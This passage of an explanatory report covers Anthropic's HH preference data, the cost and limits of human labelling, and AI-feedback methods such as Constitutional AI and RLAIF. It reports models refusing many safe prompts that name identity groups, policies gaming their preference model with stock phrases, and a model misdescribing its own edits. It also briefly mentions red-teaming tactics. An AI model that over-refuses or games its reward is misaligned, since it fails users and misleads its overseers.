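The harmlessness data clearly taught the models to refuse, and to some extent to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. But the GPT-2 model trained on the full data also refused a third of the safe requests. Some of these replies may only have expressed confusion, since the researchers counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of this model's replies, often because it said it had not understood. After training on helpfulness data alone, the word appeared in 0.1% of replies. The model trained on the full data seems to have learned the evasions that make up much of the chosen text.

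Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into each of 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, making 2,500 prompts. The GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "Hispanic", but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness prompts, where red-teamers used them to provoke abuse, while "young" and "old" are more common in the helpfulness prompts. A model trained on both could learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of danger.

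The filtered data were meant to test this explanation, and the results partly support it. Models trained without the identity terms refused fewer safe prompts about almost every group. On the ordinary XSTest prompts, however, Pythia did not refuse fewer safe requests, and all three models refused fewer unsafe ones. Removing the prompts removed some safety training along with the unwanted associations, so part of the improvement may come from the models refusing less in general.

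The training method probably made the problem worse. A preference model can learn something useful from two bad replies, because it only has to pick the less bad one. But the DPO recipe first trains the model to imitate the chosen replies, and nearly nine in ten of those in the harmlessness data are harmful or unhelpful. Chehbouni and colleagues did not test a version without this first step, and their models were small, so a larger model trained in Anthropic's way might have learned less of the bad behaviour.

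Their survey of 100 papers suggests that researchers no longer make this distinction between the data and the goal. Half of the papers mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and researchers tend to treat it as an unavoidable result of making models safe. Some conflict is unavoidable, since an answer that helps a would-be murderer is harmful. But refusing a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group does not make a model safer. Bai and colleagues had themselves blamed part of their difficulty on how they collected the red-teaming data.

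## Which parts needed people, and what limited their growth

Some descriptions of the HH dataset credit people with all of it. *Safer-Instruct* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) presents a method for producing safety comparisons automatically, and its introduction cites Anthropic's paper for the claim that annotators must write the provocative prompts and also "provide both preferred and dispreferred responses". Its review of earlier work correctly explains that models usually generated the replies. The difference matters to anyone trying to automate the process, because Anthropic had already automated the part that required the most writing.

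### Who made each component

| Component | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Opening requests | Crowdworkers |
| Follow-up turns | Crowdworkers, responding to the reply they had just picked |
| Replies | Models, apart from human edits in less than 10% of the online data |
| Labels | Crowdworkers |
| Criteria | Anthropic's researchers wrote brief instructions, and crowdworkers interpreted them |
| Quality checks | Anthropic's researchers, mostly by reading samples of the workers' writing |
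| Requests used in reinforcement learning | Crowdworkers (137,000) and a language model (369,000) |

People supplied most of the components but only a small part of the text. *Llama 2* reports that requests in the helpfulness data average 18 tokens and replies 88, so models wrote about five-sixths of a typical conversation. In the rejection-sampled batch, a preference model also discarded most of the candidate replies before a worker saw any.

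In the last row of the table, a model did work that people had done earlier in the project. Reinforcement learning required requests for the policy to answer, but no human replies or labels, because the preference model scored the answers. Bai and colleagues gave a large language model about ten good human requests and had it write more like them. The model produced 369,000 of the 506,000 requests, or 73%. Policies learned about equally fast from either source, so the researchers combined them for variety. They did not report whether a policy trained only on the model's requests would have ended up as good.

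OpenAI divided the work differently for InstructGPT. Its contractors wrote full answers for the model to imitate, whereas Anthropic's only handwritten examples at that stage were the fourteen conversations behind context distillation. According to figures from Ouyang and colleagues, the contractors also wrote 89% of the prompts for the imitation stage, but only 20% of those for the preference model and none for reinforcement learning. Customers supplied the rest. For some of the handwritten prompts, a contractor wrote one general instruction with several examples, and OpenAI made several training prompts from it by picking different examples each time.

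### Limits of cost and limits of judgement

Paying for more of the same work removes some obstacles to a larger or better dataset, but not others. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on which of two replies is better. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If one reply is misleading and each person has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time, and adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. Paying for more votes can therefore settle comparisons where people can barely see the difference, but correcting an error that most of them share takes better judgement.

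### Labels go stale

Each label records which of two replies a person preferred. Nearly all the replies in the HH dataset came from Anthropic's models of 2021 and 2022, so those models' faults determined what could be learned from the labels. If a model often goes off topic, many labels will favor replies that stay on topic. Once training has fixed that fault, the same labels are little help in fixing the faults that remain.

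Ziegler and colleagues had already planned for this in 2019. They started with some labels and collected the rest during training, with three-quarters of those due by the halfway point. If the labellers fell behind, training paused until they caught up. The researchers retrained the preference model 19 times. Collecting labels during training was important for summaries but not for the simpler style tasks, in which the model continued a passage in a particular style.

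*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited data collected at the start may not make this unnecessary if the preference model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Fitting a straight line to a curve has the same problem. The line that best fits the left end of the curve fits the right end poorly, and more points from the left end do not improve it there. As the policy changes, it moves along the curve, away from the replies that people judged.

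The usual remedy is to collect new labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes the problem as tractable because developers can collect fresh judgements after each stretch of policy training. Collecting too often wastes information in the existing labels, but if developers wait too long, the policy drifts to replies that the preference model scores unreliably. Developers also need human labels on the new replies to detect that this has happened. If the policy has stopped producing varied replies, new labels may not correct an earlier error, because people have no better alternative to choose.

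For Llama 2, Meta kept collecting new comparisons because a preference model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them. It did the same for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human comparisons. Meta trained its preference models on everything it had collected so far, but used only the latest batches to train policies with DPO. The older comparisons were evidently still useful, but less so for training the policy directly.

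Staleness limits growth mostly through cost, because developers have to keep buying new data. This is a bigger problem for a university group than for Meta. Staleness also affects everyone who still trains on the HH files, since nobody has added to them.

### Hours of live work

The comparisons were slow to collect because a worker had to read each reply before writing the next message. Ganguli and colleagues reported a red-teaming pace of ten conversations, or about 40 comparisons, an hour. At that pace, 160,000 comparisons would take 4,000 hours. The contractors who judged Atari clips for Christiano and colleagues made about 1,000 comparisons an hour.

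Still, 4,000 hours is only about two years of full-time work for one person, or 130 hours each for 30 people. Many people can talk to a model at once, so the total number of hours probably did not limit the dataset's size, even if the helpfulness task was considerably slower than red-teaming.

Scheduling and supervision were harder to expand. Each new model needed new conversations, which workers could not start until the model existed. With rejection sampling, they also had to wait for complete replies, because the interface could not show a reply until the preference model had selected it. Anthropic's quality control depended on researchers reading the work of the 20 or so most prolific workers and talking to about 30 every day. With ten times as many workers, the researchers would have had ten times as much to read or needed another way to check the work.

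*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a preference typically has no "true label" to check it against, because people can legitimately disagree. Developers can see whether the finished model is good, but only late in the process, and the result reflects everyone's labels together, so they learn little about how carefully any one person worked. They can pay for more supervisors, but it's less clear what those supervisors should look for.

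Red-teaming could also distress workers, because someone had to provoke and read each harmful reply. Anthropic's workers reported little distress. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who review or produce harmful content for a living, found more serious effects. Some workers suffered moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. The better they were at making a model produce harmful text, the worse they could feel about it. Exposure to harmful content also left people more sensitive and watchful in daily life.

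The two findings may both be right, because exposure differed so much. Red-teamers in *AURA* spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material. About 50 people made 80% of Anthropic's attacks, or about 620 conversations each. At ten or more an hour, that is at most about 62 hours over eight months, or roughly two hours a week. Anthropic's red-teamers could also choose their own topics. A much larger programme with the same people would have brought them closer to the conditions in *AURA*.

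Spreading the work over more people reduces each person's exposure, but they need to know what they are agreeing to. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) found that crowdwork platforms offer few built-in ways to anticipate or avoid distressing tasks. Workers, task designers and platforms also had different expectations about how to disclose the risks. Anthropic wrote its own warnings, so its workers were better informed than they would have been by the platform alone.

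### What a comparison costs

Published prices for a human comparison range from about 36 cents to several dollars, and they cover different things. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports the lowest, $720 for 2,000 comparisons on Mechanical Turk, some of them on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Those annotators judged ready-made replies and did not have to hold a conversation. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates the price of comparing two summaries, using Google Cloud's list price of about 11 cents per 50 words. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher price of experts. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price in Chinese yuan for three people judging the same pair.

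| Source | Price per comparison | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* | $0.36 | Ready-made pairs |
| Ganguli and colleagues | $0.38–$0.48 | Live red-teaming, at four comparisons per conversation |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | Estimate from a price list |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 (about $0.90) | Three judgements of one pair |
| Lambert | $1 or more | Typical cost in 2026 |

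Lambert adds that the price can exceed $10 per prompt. *HRLAIF* also puts the cost of comparing nine replies to one prompt at about ¥150. Its figures are approximate, since the 36 pairs those replies form would cost ¥227 at its own rate.

Harder comparisons cost more because they take longer. Anthropic's red-teamers made 40 comparisons an hour, or about 90 seconds each, including the time to write a message. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* needed seven minutes for two long replies, which would cost $1.75 at California's 2022 minimum wage, before any premium for expertise.

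If Anthropic paid red-teaming rates throughout, workers received about $60,000–$77,000 for the HH dataset. Shi and colleagues cite a similar figure, the $60,000 or more that Anthropic paid for its red-teaming transcripts, as evidence of an urgent need for cheaper methods. The need may well be urgent for a university group. But Ganguli and colleagues estimate that workers' pay was at most a tenth of the total cost of those transcripts, so a company already spending that much would have saved only a small share of its budget by paying for fewer labels.

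### What more comparisons buy

Bai and colleagues wanted to know whether to invest in more comparisons or in larger preference models. For the static helpfulness data, they fitted this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters in the preference model and D is the number of comparisons. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons on which the model's choice matches the worker's. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives an accuracy of 72%.

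The cost of three more percentage points, with the model's size unchanged, follows in three steps.

1. The last term has to equal 0.03, so log(D / 80,000) has to equal 2.
2. With natural logarithms, D / 80,000 is e^2, or about 7.4. This requires roughly 590,000 comparisons.
3. With logarithms to base 10, D / 80,000 is 100. This requires 8 million.

The paper does not state the base of the logarithms in its formula. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, allows a rough check. Doubling its comparisons raised the preference model's accuracy by about 1.8 points, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 0.4. Anthropic's formula gives 1.0 and 0.5 with natural logarithms, or 0.5 and 0.2 with base 10. Natural logarithms are closer on both counts and are the usual convention in this field. But *WebGPT* involved a different task and different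 labellers, so the comparison is weak evidence.

At Lambert's price of a dollar per comparison, the additional 510,000 would cost about half a million dollars. A model would need to be about 73 times the size to gain the same three points, again using natural logarithms. So comparisons were probably the better investment, despite the diminishing returns.

The formula is unlikely to hold far beyond the data it was fitted to. If about a quarter of the workers' labels are wrong, even a perfect preference model would agree with only about 75% of them, and the three extra points would already bring accuracy to that limit. The trend was also less regular for the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. On OpenAI's summary comparisons, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with several billion, and no simple formula described the trend.

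More accurate preference models are useful only if they lead to better policies, and gains in policy quality also diminish as data grow. Under the rule that Aouad and colleagues propose, increasing comparisons from 80,000 to 590,000 would raise the achievable improvement by about 8%, if data are the limiting factor and constants are ignored. They found a similar pattern, with a looser fit, after adding noise that reversed about a third of the labels. Their proof assumes that developers choose the pairs before seeing any labels. It does not cover weekly collection from an improving policy, so fresh comparisons might help more than the rule suggests.

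### Whether money solves the problem

Meta's experience suggests that budget was the main limit on the size of the HH dataset. Meta collected nearly nine times as many comparisons as Anthropic had published for training, and found that its preference models were still becoming more accurate with more data. *Llama 2* argues that any improvement in the preference model should, other things being equal, directly improve the assistant. Meta's annotators also wrote their own prompts, so the practical difficulties of live work did not prevent collection on this scale.

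But a larger collection becomes harder to use. As Meta's models improved, annotators more often rated two replies as nearly equal. The accuracy of Anthropic's preference model fell from 74% on the base batch to 67% on the online one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the better reply 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 55% when they differ by 0.2. The better reply's lead shrinks from 46 percentage points to 10, and detecting it with the same confidence takes about 20 times as many judgements.

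For Llama 3, Meta kept only the comparisons in which annotators had rated one reply better or significantly better than the other. As the model improved, Meta also had annotators write more complex prompts in areas where it still did badly. Both measures increased the human effort behind each comparison used in training, so the limit was still cost, which Meta could afford.

The weaker point in Meta's reasoning is its use of accuracy, meaning agreement with the annotators, as the measure of success. *Llama 2* justifies this focus by saying that ranking replies "has no ambiguity". *How Humans Help LLMs* takes the opposite view, since annotators with different preferences can both be right. A preference model can become more accurate by learning what people want, but also by learning which mistakes they tend to make.

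### Errors that more workers would not fix

Workers rewarded invented web addresses mostly because of how they were paid, rather than because they lacked judgement. Anyone can open a link, but most of the workers were on piece rates, and checking links would have lowered their hourly earnings. Anthropic could have paid them for the time or had a program test every address.

Other errors are harder to notice. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked for corrections to a short text about a shopping trip. The model corrected the text properly, but its description of the changes included a fix to the spelling "shoppe", which did not appear in the original. Comparing the two versions would reveal the error, but a reader who only wants a corrected text may not do so.

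Spotting some errors required knowledge that most workers did not have. One of Anthropic's researchers asked a trained model why a program did not shut down cleanly under Kubernetes, software for running programs on groups of computers. The model answered that Kubernetes was probably not passing on the shutdown signal. When the researcher pointed out that the documentation says otherwise, the model wrongly insisted that the signal is not sent by default. Bai and colleagues print the exchange without noting the error. A crowdworker who did not know Kubernetes would have had little reason to prefer a hesitant answer to this one, and adding more such workers would not have helped.

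Bai and colleagues thought that their workers probably had little coding expertise, and never told them to test the models' coding. In the red-teaming data, Ganguli and colleagues likewise found no attacks that asked for harmful code, such as a program to overload a website, even though the models had been trained partly on Python. They considered sharing the interface with more experts and having specialist organisations attack the models in fields such as weapons and chemistry. The released transcripts also lack a simple attack that Anthropic's own staff found, which was to ask the model to play a malicious character.

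Hiring experts solves part of the judgement problem but raises the cost. A Kubernetes engineer could have settled the question about the shutdown signal in a minute, at a higher hourly rate. This works only where someone can reliably recognise the right answer, so it becomes less useful as models take on work that experts find hard to check.

It also helps little with questions on which informed people disagree. When someone asked Anthropic's model whether two men should be allowed to marry, it first said it had no opinion, then answered yes, citing US law and public support there. Bai and colleagues thought this American focus probably came from training in English with workers based in the United States. Recruiting good workers in other countries could have produced more varied answers, but Anthropic would still have had to decide which answers its assistant should give.

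## Replacing human labels with model labels

Eight months after the HH paper, Anthropic tried putting decisions of this kind in writing. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had language models apply it. Researchers call this approach AI feedback, or RLAIF when reinforcement learning follows.

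"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" is a direct sequel to the paper that introduced the dataset, with the same lead author and many of the same researchers. They wanted to remove the evasive refusals that their workers' choices had rewarded. They also wanted training goals that people could read, since nobody can work out what tens of thousands of labels add up to, even when they are public. And they hoped to be able to change those goals without paying for a new round of labelling.

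Anthropic's researchers first tested whether models could recognise the better of two replies. They added 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtle harms, to Anthropic's existing 221. In some of the new ones, a harmless and useful reply was meant to beat an evasive one. Large models that reasoned step by step before answering did nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Because Anthropic's researchers had written the comparisons and decided the right answers, the test measured agreement with them rather than with crowdworkers.

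### Criticising and rewriting

The first stage uses a model that Anthropic trained with RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone, so it complies with most harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.

1. The model recommends an app that will do it. (The app is made up.)
2. The researchers add an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that reply. The model writes that hacking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be against the law.
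3. They add an instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new reply advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
4. They cut out everything between the request and the new reply, which leaves an ordinary exchange. They can then run it through steps 2 and 3 again.

Each principle in this stage consists of two instructions, one to criticise a reply and one to rewrite it. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many quite similar, and picked one at random for each round. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 provocative requests, which produced about 730,000 rewritten replies. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the requests during red-teaming, and a pretrained model wrote the other 140,335 (77%) after seeing some examples.

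The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten replies. To keep it helpful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests written by people.

The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones made less obvious improvements. A preference model trained on human labels scored the replies as more harmless but less helpful after each rewrite. Using more principles did not improve the harmlessness scores, though the researchers expected it to make the replies more varied.

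The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Small models wrote better replies when they criticised first, but criticising first made hardly any difference for large models. Bai and colleagues kept the step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That is a weak justification if the criticism is often wrong and the rewrite is much the same without it.

### Turning probabilities into labels

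In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two replies to each request. For the wifi request, it might decline in both, but suggest asking the neighbour for the password in reply A and call the user a criminal in reply B. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained one, then receives a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, both replies and a principle. The researchers wrote another 16 principles for this stage and again picked one at random each time. Under one of them, the feedback model must choose the less harmful reply, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

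The researchers did not just record which answer the feedback model chose. They looked at the probabilities it gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text. If these were 0.60 and 0.20, with the remainder spread over other continuations, dividing each by their sum would give 0.75 and 0.25. The label is then q = 0.75 in favour of A, and the preference model trains on this loss:

loss = −q × log P(A over B) − (1 − q) × log P(B over A)

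When q is 1, this is the ordinary loss for a human choice of A, which keeps pushing the two scores apart however large the gap already is. When q is 0.75, the loss is lowest where the preference model also gives A a probability of 0.75, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Bai and colleagues got much better results from these graded labels than from rounding them to 0 or 1. They think this is because the feedback model's probabilities matched fairly closely how often it was right. The human labels in the HH data, by contrast, all counted equally.

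The researchers also tried using the helpful RLHF model as the feedback model and having it write out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning usually ended clearly in favour of one response, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels learned to give extreme responses. To correct this, the researchers clamped every label to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target gap to about 0.4.

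This procedure produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one for each request. Anthropic combined them with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons to train a single preference model, then ran reinforcement learning as before. It added 965,442 model-written requests for reinforcement learning, so people had written about 14% of the 1.28 million requests used in that step.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

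Crowdworkers held conversations with 24 versions of the models and made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. They found the policies trained on model labels significantly more harmless than those trained on human harm labels, and also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. The version with written reasoning was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one without. Both were more harmless than the first-stage model, so training on the labels reduced harm further than rewriting alone. The new policies were almost never evasive.

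However, a change in the criterion confounded the comparison between human and model labels. Anthropic now told its workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The workers who had supplied the human harm labels had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues believe those labels had taught the older kind of policy to be evasive. The new workers were also different people, hired through the labelling company Surge AI. The new policies began reinforcement learning from the first-stage model, whereas the RLHF policies began from a pretrained one.

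The human labels therefore did worse partly because the labellers had followed older instructions. This favours the method, since the researchers could revise 16 principles themselves but would have had to collect more than 40,000 human labels again. The result does not show that a model judges harm better than a person with the same instructions.

The new policies could also exploit their preference model if trained too much, becoming overly harsh or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-teamers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers, and this seemed to help.

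People still supplied all the helpfulness labels, including those used to train the model that wrote the criticisms and rewrites. They also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and nearly a quarter of the first-stage attempts to provoke harmful responses, and they carried out the final evaluation. Bai and colleagues expected that the method could do without human helpfulness labels too, but left this for later. They had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought that a wider group should develop future ones. They also warned that automating supervision could make decisions harder to see.

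### The same comparisons with two sets of labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google, is a more direct test. The team trained on the base batches of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on OpenAI's summary comparisons, using each once with human labels and once with model labels.

1. One preference model learned from the original human labels.
2. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, labelled the same pairs of replies, and a second preference model learned from its labels. As in Anthropic's method, the labels were probabilities.
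3. Two copies of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, went through reinforcement learning, one against each preference model.
4. People judged the results without seeing any of the training labels. Three raters assessed each example.

The raters ranked replies from the different policies by helpfulness. For harmlessness, they marked each reply as harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe, which made them hard to rank. Policies trained with reinforcement learning tend to write longer replies, so the team also estimated the results for replies of equal length.

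| Result | As measured | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: model labels preferred to starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels preferred to starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: model labels preferred to human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: model labels | 88% | 91% |

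Model labels worked as well as human labels for helpfulness and summaries, and policies trained on them scored 12 points higher on harmlessness. But a policy that refused every request would score 100% on the harmlessness measure, and the team did not report how useful the harmless policies were, so some of the lead may be extra caution. The team also used a language model's judgements to help decide which version of each policy to test, which could have favoured the policies trained on a model's labels.

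With the best prompts, PaLM 2's labels matched the workers' choices on only 69.1% of helpfulness comparisons and 72.1% of harmlessness comparisons. Preference models trained on these labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, at 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness and 69.7% against 72.1% for harmlessness. The resulting policies were still as good as or better than those trained using human labels.

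This is less strange if many of the workers' labels were wrong, as the audits suggest, because disagreeing with a wrong label doesn't make a labeller less accurate. It is also more evidence that agreement with annotators is a poor measure of a preference model. An experiment on summaries compared two sets of model labels made with different prompts. The preference model trained on the first set predicted human choices 77.9% of the time, and the one trained on the second, 74.2%. Yet people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the second preference model 59% of the time.

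Combining human and model labels did not improve on human labels alone. On summaries, a policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The team suggested other combinations that might work better, such as training on model labels first and then collecting human choices between the improved replies.

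### Order bias and the size of the labeller

Model labellers can favour a reply because of where it appears in the prompt, a fault that is easy to measure. Lee and colleagues showed their labellers pairs of summaries, then swapped the order and asked again. A labeller that picks the first summary both times has chosen a different text each time, so its two choices conflict.

| Labeller | Same position chosen both times | Position usually favoured in those cases | Agreement with human choices |
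|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First (94%) | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second (91%) | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | Second (99%) | 62.7% |

The order of the replies determined more than half of the smallest model's answers. The direction of the bias also differed between models, so a developer cannot correct for it by assuming that it always favours the first reply.

The usual remedy is to ask the model in both orders and average the probabilities. Suppose a labeller gives 80% to whichever reply comes first. Reply A gets 80% in one order and 20% in the other, which averages to 50%, so the bias cancels out and the label shows no preference. If A gets 90% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the average is 75%, and the label still shows a preference for A. Averaging doubles the number of model queries and cannot supply a judgement that the model didn't make,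 but it remains standard practice. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle private information appropriately, scores every pair in both orders to cancel the order bias.

Asking the same model many times differs from asking many people, because averaging cannot remove an error that the model makes every time. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large write 16 lines of reasoning for each pair of summaries, with some randomness, and averaged the resulting labels. Agreement with human choices fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness, which may have produced worse reasoning. Using 4 lines of reasoning instead of 16 made almost no difference.

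A weak labeller can still be useful. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small labelled the summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% for labels from PaLM 2 Large. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that the most capable models do not necessarily give much better feedback. Its method still needs some existing labels, because the weak labeller is trained on them before it labels a larger set.

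Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the preference model. In this version, which they call direct RLAIF, the labeller scores each new reply from 1 to 10 during training. They average the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the labeller gives it, and rescale the result to between −1 and 1 to get the reward. For example, if the labeller gives 50% to a 7 and 50% to an 8, the average is 7.5 before rescaling. Because the labeller scores replies as the policy produces them, there are no stored labels to become outdated. People preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy trained with a preference model whose labels came from a labeller of the same size.

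### What a model label costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* puts the cost of a model label at about 6 cents, less than a tenth of its 67-cent estimate for a human one. The calculation uses OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, although PaLM 2 made the labels in the experiments. An average prompt with two summaries came to 830 tokens, at 3 cents per thousand, and the labeller's reasoning to 61 tokens, at 6 cents per thousand. Asking in both orders doubles the total:

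2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) ≈ $0.057

Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the work. At 6 cents per label, the model would cost about a sixth of the 36 cents that one team paid for each ready-made pair labelled on Mechanical Turk. Labelling 160,000 comparisons with the model would cost $9,600, while Anthropic probably paid its workers $60,000 or more for the HH dataset. But those workers also wrote the requests, which a labelling model does not do. For a company like Anthropic, the speed of model labels probably mattered more than the saving.

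### Whether the gains come from a stronger teacher

A developer who has a powerful model to label replies could also have it write them. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked which use is better. Three of them had also worked on DPO, the method for training directly on comparisons.

Developers of many open models at the time first trained them to imitate replies written by GPT-3.5, then trained them on comparisons labelled by the stronger GPT-4. The second step produced large gains, which the developers credited to AI feedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues suspected that it mostly made up for using a weaker model's replies in the first step.

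One study used requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to train several open models in different ways. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers to 805 test instructions.

- After imitating GPT-3.5, most models improved by more than 10 percentage points when they went on to train on GPT-4's labels.
- Models that simply imitated GPT-4's replies did as well or better, with no comparisons at all.
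- Models that imitated GPT-4 first and then trained on its labels gained little or nothing from the labels.

The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4. The result is more convincing because the same model, with the same instructions, labelled the training data and judged the test, which should have favoured its labels.

The researchers explained it with a simulation. A policy can give any of 100 replies, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's replies cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even a labeller that always picks the better of two replies can only choose between replies that the student writes, and hardly any of these are as good as the teacher's. After 500,000 comparisons the student has improved, but a student that imitated 500,000 of the teacher's replies does better. If the student already wrote some replies above the 80th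 percentile, comparisons could take it past the teacher and reverse the result.

Having a model write replies may also be cheaper than having it compare them. Although comparing is easier than writing for people, a model has to read the request and both replies to compare them, but only the request to write one. At the GPT-4 prices above, writing a reply of average length for the HH helpfulness data would cost about 0.6 cents. Reading the request and two replies would cost about the same, or 1.2 cents if the model reads the replies in both orders, before adding any instructions or reasoning.

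These results weaken the case for one popular way of using AI feedback, but they do not show that human labels are better. The experiments included no human labels and no tests of harmlessness. Sharma, Keh and colleagues warned against extending their conclusion to RLHF, where the gains over imitation are well documented. They suggest that people may not write very good answers in bulk but can still recognise good ones.

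The objection applies to part of *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In its main experiments, the labeller was much larger than the policy, and the team did not test whether imitating the labeller's replies would have worked as well. But in the direct version for helpfulness, the labeller was exactly the same model as the starting policy, so there was no stronger teacher, and people still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. *Constitutional AI* is also hard to explain this way, since its main policies had 52 billion parameters, the largest size in the paper. A company whose own model is the best available has nothing stronger to imitate, so it has more reason to use comparisons.

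### Later comparisons of human and model judges

More recent work has found that people and models often agree on which policy is better but differ in how often they pick a winner. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four model judges and a group of human annotators compared replies from a trained policy with those from its starting model. The model majority preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the starting model in 13.3%. The human majority preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%. Among cases with a winner, the model majority preferred the trained policy 83% of the time and the human majority 85%.

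About 41% of cases had no winner when people labelled them, compared with 23% when models did. If model labellers generally call ties this much less often than people do, some of their labels will record preferences that people do not have. The human annotators were few and not experts, and the paper presents the exercise as a rough check.

Some inconsistency comes from how the question is asked rather than who answers it. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings of individual replies and rankings of the same replies in pairs. The ratings and rankings disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both people and models. A developer who switches from comparisons to scores out of ten, as in direct RLAIF, may therefore change the labels considerably even with the same labeller.

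Several newer methods use people to guide a model labeller. In *PrivacyAlign*, two to six annotators assess a pair of reference replies to each request, and a model judge can then use their assessments when it scores new replies to the same request. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) repeatedly adds carefully checked human labels to improve a model's labelling of a larger collection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes new statistical work that combines many biased model labels with a small number of good human ones.

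### The constitution of January 2026

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with versions of Constitutional AI since 2023. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, an 84-page document by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put its length at more than 35,000 tokens in his blog post *Claude's new constitution*. In late 2025 Richard Weiss had got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of an earlier version from memory, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that this version had been part of the model's training.

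The announcement, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, describes a wider role for the document than the 2022 principles had. Claude models use it to produce several kinds of training data:

- material that helps later models learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which it might be relevant
- replies that fit its values
- rankings of possible replies.

The rankings serve the same purpose as the crowdworkers' labels. Anthropic gives no figures for how many rankings it uses, how they compare with human choices or how many human comparisons it still collects, so nobody outside the company can tell how far models have replaced human labellers.

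The new document mostly explains the reasons for its guidance, because Anthropic now thinks that models apply explained principles better in unfamiliar situations. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues give the example of a rule that Claude always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. The over-cautious models that Anthropic trained in 2022 had shown outward signs of this problem.

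Models now help people write the criteria. Askell wrote most of the constitution and Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of it, but several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. Outside reviewers, including philosophers, lawyers and clergy, also commented. Outside review matters because a model that learned its values from a document, and then ranks replies by it, is poorly suited to finding the document's flaws.

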